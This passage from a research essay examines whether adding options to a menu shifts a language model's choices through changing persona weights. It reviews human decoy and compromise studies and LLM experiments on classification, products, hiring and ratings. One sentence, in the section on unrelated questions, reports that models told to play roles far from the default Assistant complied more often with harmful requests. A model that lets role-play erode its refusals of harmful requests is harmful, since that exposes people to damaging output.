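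*Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) reported the first evidence for a compromise effect, from tests on 372 students. An option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle of the menu, and nine of the 11 increases were statistically significant. Many of these comparisons don't test regularity, because they replace one option with another instead of adding one. For example, a $299 television got 48% of choices when the third television was very cheap and 23% when it was very expensive.

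Simonson's apartment experiment gives cleaner evidence. Students chose between a flat 11 miles away with a condition rating of 90 and one six miles away with a rating of 75. The nearer flat's share rose from 50% to 66% when the list also described an unavailable flat, one mile away and in worse condition than either. Because the students could choose from the same two flats in both cases, a fixed mix of people with stable rankings would have chosen the nearer flat equally often.

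### The dispute over robustness

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that decoys work only when numbers describe every attribute. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or judged products by brand and flavour, and found no decoy effect in any of them. In one study, adding a diluted grape drink seemed to reduce the normal grape drink's share, from 53% to 39%, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

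They then varied only how the probabilities were shown. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and some also saw a decoy for the riskier gamble, a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities were numbers, the decoy doubled the riskier gamble's share, from 14% to 28%. When the probabilities were shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. A second experiment with smaller prizes had similar results. The share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

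*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce a decoy effect, which yielded only 11 reliable effects. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that this result is to be expected when people care more about other things or are unlikely to notice that the decoy is inferior. His reply is a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but it implies that the effect may be absent from many ordinary purchases.

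The claim about numbers turned out to be too strong. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied whether options appeared as numbers or bar graphs, the table layout and the order of the options. They found a decoy effect in 23 of 24 conditions. When choices of the decoy are excluded, people picked the target 62% of the time with numbers and 58% with graphs, where 50% would mean no effect. This doesn't contradict the null results for tastes and photographs, because bar graphs still show exact quantities.

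The size of the effects also depends on the measure. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. Added options reliably changed the relative shares of the original options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's share of all choices. People therefore break the constant-ratio rule much more clearly than they break regularity. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 effects in product choice and found that experiments are still mostly unrealistic, above all because the choices cost participants nothing. The attraction and compromise effects had the best support in realistic settings.

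The largest study of real purchases found a very small effect. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They took prices from the sales records and quality ratings from a wine app, and inferred each shop's selection from what its customers bought that day. They looked at 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other better rated. When one of the pair beat the average of the remaining wines on both price and rating, preference between the two shifted towards it by roughly 1%. The shift was much weaker among frequent wine buyers.

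In this study, unlike in a randomized experiment, the kinds of buyer may differ from one set of wines to another. A shop's selection may reflect its customers, so shops with different wines may also have different kinds of buyer. Devine and colleagues adjusted for the number of wines on sale, their prices and ratings, and weekends, but not for the shop. By the limit derived earlier for persona weights, a shift of one percentage point requires the odds between two kinds of buyer to change by only about 4%. Differences between the shops' customers could therefore account for an effect of this size, even if no buyer reacts to decoys.

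### The same chooser with different weights on attributes

Some explanations assume a single chooser who weights each attribute differently depending on the menu. Huber and colleagues suggested that people judge a difference against the range of values on offer. Suppose a traveller divides the difference in fares by the gap between the highest and lowest fares on the list, does the same for journey times, and weights the two results equally. If the list has only the train T and the flight O, the flight costs 120 pounds more and saves three hours. Each difference is the full range, so both ratios are 1 and the traveller is indifferent.

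The worse train, D, takes six hours, which stretches the range of times to four hours and leaves the range of fares unchanged. The three hours saved by flying now count for three quarters, while the extra fare still counts for one, so the traveller prefers T. Adding D has in effect lowered the value of an hour from 40 pounds to 30.

The original decoy experiment supports this idea only in part. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute raised the target's share by 13 percentage points, compared with four points for decoys that added an intermediate value on its stronger attribute. But decoys that widened the range further had no greater effect, although the account predicts that an eight-hour train would help T more than a six-hour one.

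Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer set out in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, uses the average instead of the range. An option's attribute gets extra weight if it stands out from the menu average. Adding D raises the average journey from 3.5 to 4.3 hours, so T goes from 43% to 15% slower than average, and its slowness stands out less. The average fare falls from 120 to 105 pounds, so the flight goes from 50% to 71% more expensive than average. Both changes help T, but the flight's speed also stands out more, so the outcome depends on exactly how the theory turns these gaps into weights.

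Other models give more weight to some comparisons between options than to others. In one that Hasan and colleagues describe, an option's score is a weighted sum of its comparisons with the other options, and comparisons between similar options count for more. For a traveller who values an hour at 40 pounds, T and the flight each have a total cost of 260 pounds and D costs 315, so both beat D by 55 pounds. If the comparison with D has a weight of 0.8 for T and 0.2 for the flight, T gains 44 points from it and the flight gains 11. In decision field theory, an older model, attention switches between fare and time while preferences build up. Similar options inhibit each other, and a clearly inferior option ends up strengthening the similar one that beats it.

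The order of the options provides some evidence for comparison models. In the four orders where the target and the decoy were next to each other, the target got between 60% and 66% of the choices that didn't go to the decoy. In the two orders where the rival was between them, the target got 56% and 57%. People naturally compare neighbouring options. A theory in which a different self takes over would need a further reason for the decoy's position to matter.

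In all these models, the traveller stays the same but values the options differently. From bookings of T and O alone, we can't tell a traveller whose value of an hour has dropped to 30 pounds from one whose thrifty side has gained weight. The corporate-rate label described earlier could distinguish the two, because range and salience models use only the fares and times on the list.

### The same tastes with different options noticed

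People also overlook options, and adding an option can change which ones they notice. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, describe a chooser with one fixed ranking who notices a random subset of the menu and takes the best option in it. Suppose a traveller always prefers train T to the flight and the flight to train D, but often looks only at flights. Adding D to the list makes the traveller more likely to notice the trains, and so to choose T.

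| | T and O listed | T, O and D listed |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller notices only the flight | 60% | 30% |
| Traveller notices everything | 40% | 70% |
| Traveller books T | 40% | 70% |

These booking rates are the same as in the example where D changed the persona weights, but here only the set of options the traveller considers changes. This traveller would choose T every time if they always read the whole list.

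Without some restriction on attention, the model could fit any choices, because people might have noticed only what they chose. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that removing an option never makes people less likely to consider a particular set of the remaining options. In the table, the probability of noticing only the flight rises from 30% to 60% when D is removed, which satisfies this condition.

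They prove that if adding D makes T more popular, the traveller must prefer T to D, because the extra bookings of T have to come from occasions when the traveller noticed D and still took T. This makes the model testable, because preferences revealed this way must not contradict each other.

Shifting persona weights can produce such a contradiction. In the earlier example with a backpacker persona, adding a slow, cheap coach to T and the flight raised T's share from 40% to 52.5%. Under random attention, this means the chooser must prefer T to the coach. Suppose the executive persona has 85% of the weight when the list contains only the flight and the coach. The other two personas choose the coach, so its share is 15%. Adding T restores the full list and its weights, which raises the coach's share to 17.5%, so the chooser must also prefer the coach to T. No single ranking can satisfy both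 requirements, but three personas can produce these shares if their weights shift this way. It would be odd for a list with a coach to suggest an executive so strongly, but it is possible under the persona account.

### The same person with new information

People may also infer what others like from the options on a menu. Huber and colleagues suggested that students might have assumed at first that every option on the list was popular. If someone wants to choose what others choose, and takes two cheap beers on the list as a sign that people like cheap beer, they have a reason to pick the better of the two.

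The marketing scholar Birger Wernerfelt proposed in the 1990s that people can learn about their own tastes from the options they are offered. Many travellers know that they mind long journeys about as much as most people do, but not what an hour is worth to them in pounds. If a list runs from a slow, cheap coach to a fast, expensive flight, the middle option probably suits them.

Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 40% chance that an hour of their time is worth 20 pounds and a 60% chance that it is worth 100. The expected value of an hour is then 68 pounds, and they book the flight. If adding the coach as an option multiplies the odds of the lower value by six, its probability rises to 80% and the expected value of an hour falls to 36 pounds. The total cost is then 240 pounds for T, 252 for the flight and 344 for the coach, so the traveller books T.

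This calculation is identical to the one for an assistant that averages its personas' utilities with menu-dependent weights. Here the weights are the traveller's beliefs about which tastes are theirs. In both cases, a list that the chooser knows to be random should have no effect. Wernerfelt's explanation requires the traveller to be uncertain about their own tastes, but a mixture of personas can produce a reversed choice even when there is no uncertainty about any persona's tastes.

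Emir Kamenica gave the idea a basis in market behaviour in 2008. In *Reason-based choice*, De Clippel and Eliaz (2012) summarise his result that if a monopolist has enough rational but uninformed customers, there can be an equilibrium in which those customers show attraction or compromise effects. The seller has an incentive to design its range around what people want, so customers can learn from the range. De Clippel and Eliaz object that people show the same effects in experiments where there is no seller to learn from. This weakens the market account as a complete explanation, although people could bring a habit of learning from shops into the laboratory.

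The wine data fit the idea that people learn from menus, since frequent buyers should have less to learn from a shop's selection. But the data fit other explanations equally well. Devine and colleagues suggest that frequent buyers may choose from habit, and that app ratings may be a poor guide to how they judge quality.

### Several selves who strike a bargain

Simonson attributed both effects to people's need for reasons to justify their choices. Someone torn between a cheap option and a good one can point out that the cheap one beats the decoy, which is true whatever their tastes. He tested this by telling some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for their reasons. The decoy effect was on average 17 percentage points larger in this group than among students whose answers were confidential. The compromise effect differed by only 2.6 points, which was not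 significant, so this experiment supports the explanation for decoys but not for compromises.

De Clippel and Eliaz model the weighing of reasons as a negotiation between two selves, each with a fixed ranking of the options. Each self gives an option one point for every available option it ranks lower. Every option therefore has two scores, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest.

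If the selves are the thrifty and executive personas, the thrifty self ranks T first, D second and the flight last, while the executive self ranks the flight first, T second and D last.

| Menu | Option | Thrifty self's points | Executive self's points | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {T, O} | T | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {T, O} | O | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {T, O, D} | T | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {T, O, D} | O | 0 | 2 | 0 |
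| {T, O, D} | D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two options, the bargain is a tie, which a coin toss might settle. Adding D gives T a point from each self. The executive self now ranks D last instead of T, but the thrifty self still ranks the flight last, so T wins. A compromise effect works the same way. If one self cares only about fares and the other only about time, adding the coach makes T the only option that neither self ranks last.

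The compromise between the two selves has changed, although each self has kept the same ranking and influence. Bargaining with fixed and equal influence can therefore produce a decoy effect, which drawing a persona or averaging utilities with fixed weights cannot. If a language model simulated one character with two conflicting motives, it might behave this way, and a researcher who inferred a shift in persona weights from its choices would be wrong.

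The bargaining model predicts no effect from some options that could shift persona weights. For example, a train that costs 200 pounds and takes seven hours is worse than both T and the flight. Both selves rank it last, so T and the flight each gain a point from both selves and remain tied. But if such trains are more common in the thrifty persona's texts, the persona weights would still shift in T's favour. De Clippel and Eliaz also count only feasible options, so the unavailable flat in Simonson's experiment should have made no difference, yet the nearer flat's share rose by 16 points. People may draw on comparisons with things they can't have, which would be easy to add to the model.

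### Inferring selves and prompting personas

Nobody can observe a person's selves separately, which is a difficulty for both the bargaining model and Manzini and Mariotti's two-ranking theory, the closest human counterpart to shifting persona weights. De Clippel and Eliaz show how to recover two rankings from a person's choices, but only if the person bargains in the way they describe. They limit their model to two selves and note that some related models can fit any choices if they have enough selves.

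A researcher who studies a language model can instead ask for the thrifty persona by name and offer it both the short list and the long one. If it books T from both lists, and the executive persona books the flight from both, neither persona shows a decoy effect alone. People can be asked to imagine being thrifty, but they keep their own habits of attention. Similarly, a persona described in a prompt may not choose as it would when an ordinary list of trains brings it out.

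## What happens when options are added to a language model's list

Adding an option to a list often changes how a model chooses between the existing options. This alone is not evidence that persona weights have shifted, because a fixed-weight mixture can also break the constant-ratio rule and even change its most frequent answer. But if each persona is regular, a fixed-weight mixture can't make an existing option more likely. The evidence an experiment gives about the weights therefore depends on which condition it tests and on whether the researchers controlled the order of the options, since a new option can also move others up or down the list.

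### One extra label

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the constant-ratio rule on Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* Jev is a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The tasks were to match texts to labels, such as the purpose of a message to a bank or the topic of a news story.

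For each text, they took the right label and the highest-scoring wrong label from a preliminary run. They offered Jev these two labels alone and then added a third. The third label was unrelated to the text, drawn at random from the same set, similar to the right label, similar to the wrong label, or a paraphrase of the wrong label. They used every order of the options and repeated the calls so they could separate the effect of the new label from those of order and chance. The analysis covers 647 texts on which the right and the wrong label each had at least a 5% chance of being chosen.

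They measured how far the added label moved the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds between the right and the wrong label. The unit is the nat, and a shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the two main sets of texts, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats, depending on the kind of label added. That would move a label's probability from 50% to between 55% and 63%. These figures ignore the direction of the shift and exclude random variation between calls, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

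On average, adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the odds towards the right label by 0.10 nats, which is the direction of a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have moved them towards the wrong label. Adding a label similar to the right one had no detectable average effect. However, the labels had no attributes such as price and quality, so none of them was an inferior version of another, as a decoy is. Rajput and colleagues leave experiments with true decoys to future work.

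The paraphrase had the largest effect. On average, the right label's share fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while the wrong label's fell from 34.4% to 23.6% and the paraphrase got 12.4%. Under the constant-ratio rule, a new option with 12.4% would have reduced the right label's share to 57.5%. The rule therefore fails, but regularity holds for these averages, because neither original label gained. A fixed mix of consistent personas reproduces them exactly:

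| Weight | Choice between the two original labels | Choice once the paraphrase is added |
|---|---|---|
| 64.0% | Right label | Right label |
| 1.6% | Right label | Paraphrase |
| 10.8% | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
| 23.6% | Wrong label | Wrong label |

The results for unrelated labels are harder to explain this way. These labels got at most 0.1% of the probability, yet they typically shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats in the main sets. Under regularity, the odds can move only because the new label takes probability from the original labels. If the wrong label starts at 30% and loses 0.1 percentage points, the log odds move by 0.003 nats. So on at least some texts, one of the original labels must have gained at the other's expense, which fixed weights and regular personas do not allow. Adding an unrelated label also changed Jev's top answer on 5.6% of the banking texts, while repeating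 the same call changed it on 1.0%. Since the new label was almost never the answer, most of these changes break contraction consistency.

This calculation isn't a full test of regularity, because Jev rounds its probabilities to whole percentages and the shifts are averages over many texts. Jev returns probabilities without writing any text, so there is no particular reason to think of it as a mix of personas. Its odds could depend on the list simply because it processes all the options together.

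### Longer lists and separate scores

The shifts grew steadily as the list got longer. With unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats for four options to 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. With labels from the same set, it reached 0.80. The two original labels kept their positions at the top of the list in this part of the analysis. The longest unrelated lists moved the odds against the right label and cut Jev's accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

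Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two small models that they ran themselves. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding one label shifted its log odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, as expected when no option's score depends on the others. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pre-trained language model, they put the whole list in the prompt and read off the probability of each label. Adding one label typically shifted this model's log odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

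This fits the persona account, because a model must read the list to treat it as evidence about who is choosing, but it also fits any other theory in which the options affect one another's scores. The Qwen model also chose the right label from a pair only 55% of the time on these difficult texts, so it may have had little useful information except the list. Jev itself can score options separately if the user asks a yes-or-no question about each one. This removed nearly all the dependence on the list, but the highest-scoring label was right 8.7 percentage points less often.

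*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) repeats the test on Laya, a similar model that is openly available. Each longer list contained all the options from the shorter ones, with the right answer in a random position. The researchers tracked the odds between the right answer and one randomly chosen rival. Each time the number of options doubled, the log odds moved towards the right answer by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. These figures describe the raw scores, before the model rescales them into probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with Jev's. In the standard version of Laya, the rescaling depends on the length of the list, which would change the reported odds even if the raw scores stayed the same.

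This direction differs from the one for Jev's longest lists, perhaps because Rajput and colleagues used the strongest wrong label as the rival. A random rival is usually much weaker, and extra options may have made Laya more decisive only about easy comparisons. Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to the right answer or the rival.

Laya's top answers were also inconsistent. In 22% to 38% of the cases where it got the longest list wrong, the right answer had beaten every rival in separate two-option questions. Each of these cases violates contraction consistency, but a mix with fixed weights can violate it too. The earlier mix usually preferred any single bus to the train, but chose the train most often when there were three buses. Both this result and the change in odds can therefore occur without the weights changing.

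An option's position can produce similar effects. *Overwhelmed by Choice* finds that models' answers shift towards the start of a list as it gets longer, even when the numbering runs backwards. An option near the top could therefore gain from a longer list, whatever the added options are. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites tests in which AI shopping agents chose a product from the top half of the display 77% of the time. If an experimenter always adds the decoy below the target, part of the apparent decoy effect may come from position.

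### Decoys among products and job candidates

Early decoy experiments on language models used systems that are now several generations old. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. In one condition, each model chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or homes, described by price and quality. In the other, it also saw a decoy that was inferior to one of the two, called the target.

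The researchers presented the options in every order and compared the target's share of all choices with and without the decoy, so a rise when the decoy is added violates regularity. The table shows the change in percentage points. The tuned GPT-3 model had also been trained on human feedback.

| Model family | Target is the expensive product: before → after tuning | Target is the cheaper product: before → after tuning |
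|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −15 → −2 | −17 → +8 |
| T5 | +2 → −18 | −15 → +20 |
| Mistral | +3 → +24 | −5 → −3 |

The figure was higher after tuning in five of the six comparisons, although the difference for Mistral with a cheaper target was not significant. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias, but only three of the six figures for tuned models are positive, so this is weaker evidence for a general decoy effect than their conclusion implies. They tested GPT-4 with one example question in the prompt and found a rise of 38 points for expensive targets and 5 points for cheaper ones, the latter not significant.

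The original GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, which explains its negative figures. If all orders are equally common, a model that always chooses the last option picks the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three. The target's share falls by 17 points, close to the measured falls of 15 and 17. Balancing the order kept this bias from being mistaken for a decoy effect, but the bias could still have hidden a real one.

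The large fall for the tuned T5 model has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive product almost every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead.

The positive figures mean either the weights moved or some persona was irregular. They don't show how far any weights moved, because the researchers recorded one definite answer to each question, and a small shift can reverse it.

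Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, measured probabilities instead. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as a fair recruiter and described two qualifications as equally important. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had six in clinical decision-making and three in patient care. The decoy had two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care, which is worse than the first candidate on both but better than the second on patient care.

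They averaged over all six orders of the candidates. For GPT-3.5, they read the probabilities directly from the model, and for GPT-4, they collected 600 answers in each condition. The decoy raised the target's share of all choices for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. These increases violate regularity, so they require moving weights or irregular personas. Four descriptions of the recruiter made no significant difference, and neither did a detailed warning about decoys.

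The exception was a mechanical engineering job with GPT-4, where one qualification was an academic degree. An effect appeared there once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov also tried decoys with many other combinations of qualifications. These usually helped whichever candidate they were inferior to, but a decoy worse than both candidates had little effect, as the bargaining model of de Clippel and Eliaz predicts. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, for instance when the added candidate had one year of one qualification and eight of the other, which put the target between the other two.

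A superior candidate without a work permit sometimes helped the target too, although less consistently. People show a similar effect, but *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that most models of context-dependent choice do not explicitly cover options that people can see but not choose. With GPT-3.5, the decoy generally helped the target only when the two had the same gender, even though just a pronoun indicated the decoy's gender. A theory based only on the candidates' qualifications can't explain this gender effect.

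### Later tests with simulated customers

A later experiment found no decoy effect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared 501 people with "digital twins", language models each prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Each person and each twin made three choices: one between two products, one with a decoy added, and one with an added option that made the target the middle one. The researchers invented the printers, televisions and phone plans for the study, so the models could not have learned the expected answers in training.

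People chose the target significantly more often when there was a decoy, but the twins did not. People showed no compromise effect, and the twins showed a significant reversal, choosing the target less often when it was the middle option. The study measured how often the target itself was chosen, so this comparison tests regularity. The twins did not violate regularity, which allows an added option to take choices from an existing one, so their results don't require the weights to move. Peng and colleagues varied the order of the three tasks, but their description of the method doesn't mention varying the order of the products within a task.

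The persona account would predict the missing decoy effect if a long life story keeps a model playing roughly one person, as Kang and colleagues suggest. The prompts contained about 128,000 characters about each person, and an extra printer is very weak evidence by comparison. But the twins also chose the target much more often than people did, with or without the added option, which left less room for the decoy to increase its share. Repeating the test without the personal information, and with products between which the twins' choices are more evenly split, would help separate these explanations.

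Recent work on shopping agents has mostly examined influences other than added options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) varies prices, sellers' cues and product order. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, keep the number of options fixed and add content such as marketing phrases to one of the inferior options. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* includes decoys in its model of how sellers might exploit shopping agents, but relies on Itzhak and colleagues for evidence that language models respond to decoys. Itzhak and colleagues' results were mixed and came from older models, so they are weak evidence that a current agent would respond in the same way.

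### When the outcome is a rating

Some results that look like decoy effects do not test any of the conditions on choice. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked nine models and 617 people to rate the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. The target article, which contained misinformation, appeared either with a more obviously false article, the decoy, or with a random article in the decoy's place. The decoy appeared above the target half the time and below it the other half.

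Liu and He ran each prompt 45 times. In their tables, the rows for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku repeat averages from Llama 3 70B, so it is safer to leave them out. The other seven models each rated articles on three treatments, which gives 21 comparisons. The decoy significantly raised the target's rating in 12 and lowered it in three. For example, GPT-4o's average rating for one target rose from 3.02 to 3.51.

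In those comparisons, the prompt included the model's ratings from earlier searches in the same session. When the model judged each search separately, only five of the 21 comparisons showed a significant rise and six showed a fall. Among people, no treatment had a significant effect overall, although some subgroups showed one.

These results show that ratings depend on context, but a higher rating for the target does not mean anyone would choose it over a more accurate article. The raters may have used the scale differently after seeing something worse. The results are also compatible with fixed persona weights if each persona rates an article by comparing it with the others.

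Survey questions raise a similar problem. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a model is asked how important family is. The model gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7% when "not at all important" is among the answers, and 75% and 15% when it isn't. Adding an answer that is hardly ever chosen raises "very important" by nine points, which violates regularity. But the answers on a scale help define one another. "Not very important" means something different when it is the lowest answer, so one could argue that the options themselves have changed.

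### Why the effects point in different directions

An added option can have two opposing effects on an existing one. Let menu B be menu A with an option added. The change in the probability of an existing option x is exactly

P(x | B) − P(x | A) = Σ_k [w_k(B) − w_k(A)] p_k(x | A) − Σ_k w_k(B) [p_k(x | A) − p_k(x | B)]

The first sum is the effect of the change in weights. The second is the probability that the added option takes from x, which is never negative for regular personas. In the earlier example of a slow, cheap coach, the change in weights added 30 percentage points to the train's share and the coach took 17.5 from it, so the train gained 12.5.

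A decoy that nobody wants takes almost no share from the target, so even a small shift in weights towards personas that like the target can raise its share. A paraphrase takes a lot from the label it resembles. In Rajput and colleagues' test, a paraphrase of the wrong label took nearly 11 percentage points from it, which would have hidden any modest shift in that label's favour. So experiments with inferior products and with near-duplicates can give opposite results even if the model responds to the list in the same way.

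The tasks also differ in how much they depend on preferences. Someone choosing between a cheap phone and a good one can reasonably favour either, so personas may disagree, and a shift between them could change the choice. A message to a bank usually has one correct label, so personas trying to find it should mostly agree. When they agree, an extra label can change the answer only by affecting how well the model judges the text.

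When a model already chooses a product nearly every time, a decoy can't raise that product's share much but can lower it a lot. This explains the fall for the tuned T5 model and may partly explain the results for the digital twins. A clear test needs a target that starts near 50%, a decoy that is rarely chosen, and trials with the options in every order. The hiring experiment comes closest to this design, so its decoy effects are the best evidence so far that adding an option can change a language model's choices more than a fixed mix of regular personas allows.

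## How to tell a change of persona from other causes

A shift in persona weights could explain the decoy effects in the hiring experiment, but if the weights can take any value on any menu, they could explain any other result too. If each option has a persona that likes it best, and that persona's weight on each menu equals the share of choices the option gets, the mixture reproduces any data exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the persona weights shifted.

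### How few personas are enough

Definite choices raise the same problem, and surprisingly few personas are enough to explain them. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proved that N − 1 rankings can always account for someone's choices from every possible menu drawn from N options, if a different ranking can apply to each menu. Take an option b that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each other option a, make a ranking with a first and b second. If the person chooses a from some menu, the ranking headed by a explains it. If the person chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so some option x is missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking headed by x.

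The usual decoy test has three options, so two rankings can explain any result. Even the ordinary rankings of the thrifty and executive personas explain every pattern of choices in which the assistant never books train D when the better train T is available. A decoy test with these options can therefore count against the two personas only if the assistant makes the obvious mistake of booking D over T.

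Larger menus test a persona explanation more strictly if the number of personas stays small. Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. With 20 options, some patterns need 19 rankings. A researcher who names two personas in advance and then tests many menus could therefore easily be proved wrong. Manzini and Mariotti's conditions for two rankings allow a similar test of choice probabilities.

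Counting rankings can also be misleading. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, but it takes four rankings to explain their choices when there are 16 wines. Always choosing the middle option takes more than 40 rankings when there are 100 options. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a good explanation also needs a simple account of when each ranking applies. For language models, Bayes' rule would have to provide that account.

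Averaging the personas' utilities does not avoid the problem. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied theories that combine several selves' preferences into one decision. Even a theory that fully specifies how the preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. The number of selves that guarantees a fit grows in proportion to the number of violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that under one further assumption, at most five selves per violation are generally enough.

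The persona account therefore needs evidence from outside the choices it is meant to explain.

### Causes that need no persona

The position of the options is the simplest alternative explanation to a change of persona. Khan and colleagues put Laya's options in 24 random orders, and its top answer changed for 31% of the questions. After further training on shuffled lists, it changed for 11%, and a version that lays out the options in parallel had no changes. Position can also strengthen another effect. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the log odds moved towards the right label by 0.57 nats if the paraphrase came first and 0.36 nats if it came last. Averaging over orders removes a preference for a position, but the remaining effect depends on which orders are included in the average.

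Similar answers can also take probability from each other, whichever persona is choosing, as the wrong label and its paraphrase did. Giving the options neutral names should remove an effect that comes only from the names. Rajput and colleagues renamed options in the style of "Option 37" and moved the original label into a description. The effects were as large as before or larger, so similar names alone do not explain them.

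The options can also affect one another's scores because the model processes them together. In Laya, each option has its own internal state, and the final layers let these states influence one another before the model scores the options. Like Jev, Laya has no apparent character to simulate. A chatbot reads its options as part of the prompt, so they could also affect one another's scores without any change of persona.

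The answer format can hide a model's preferences or make it appear to have ones it lacks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, independently varying the polarity of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The largest apparent biases towards "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the words and their positions. But several of the newest models strongly favoured one verdict, and the usual test, flipping the question, did not reveal this. Huang also let models state their decisions in free text, which a second model transcribed. The results agreed well with a separate graded measure of the models' views. Decoy experiments could record bookings in the same way.

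Some habits belong to a model whichever persona it plays. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks in which different models took turns playing the same personas. With four models in the network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comments per post measure how other agents reacted, and don't directly measure choices from menus, but the same rotation would work as a test for decoy effects. If the size of a decoy effect depends mostly on the model and hardly on the persona, a shift between personas is a less likely cause.

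### Questions about something else

A persona is more than a taste in trains, so a change of persona should affect other answers too. Suppose the thrifty persona opens an email to a stranger with "Hi" 80% of the time and the executive persona does so 20% of the time. With the earlier weights, adding D to the list raises the thrifty persona's weight from 0.4 to 0.7. If the user shows the list and then asks for an email about something else, the share that open with "Hi" should rise from 44% to 62%. For two personas and any unrelated answer y,

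P(y | B) − P(y | A) = [w(B) − w(A)] · [p₁(y) − p₂(y)]

where w is the weight of persona 1, and p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that each persona gives answer y. The researcher can measure p₁ and p₂ beforehand by prompting for each persona. Dividing the change in the answers by the difference between the personas then gives the shift in weights, which is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3 here. Every unrelated question should give roughly the same figure.

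Neither a preference for the top of the list nor competition between similar names would explain a change in how emails begin. A revised guess about what the user wants might change how the assistant writes the user's emails, but it should not change the assistant's own preferences, such as which of two tasks it would rather do. Asking about those preferences as well can help distinguish a revised guess from a change of persona.

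The unrelated question should come before any booking, because a booking becomes part of the text and affects later answers. It should also be in the same message as the list of trains, because a shift caused by the list might be gone one message later. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on their measure of persona depended mostly on the latest user message.

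They also found some spill-over between questions. They gave models 275 roles and, in each role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. Models complied more often when their first answer was further from the default Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, an instruction to play a role is a much stronger cue than a list of options, and it was still in the conversation at the second question. Jev's separate questions within one call did not affect each other, but Jev may process them separately.

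### Answers that go together

If the assistant draws one of several personas for each conversation, its answers within a conversation should be correlated. With D on the list, it should open with "Hi" in 80% of the conversations where it books T and in 20% of those where it books the flight. A single noisy chooser with no lasting character would open with "Hi" 62% of the time, whichever it booked.

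*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind, in which answers are independent once the persona is known. It is a form of latent class analysis, a standard method for finding hidden groups in people's answers. For the two personas here, about a third of the variation in greetings would be between conversations and the rest within them.

Experiments with assigned personas show that this proportion depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *Stable Personas*, the persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in personality scores. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which measured features of the models' language, differences between personas accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B and 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her.

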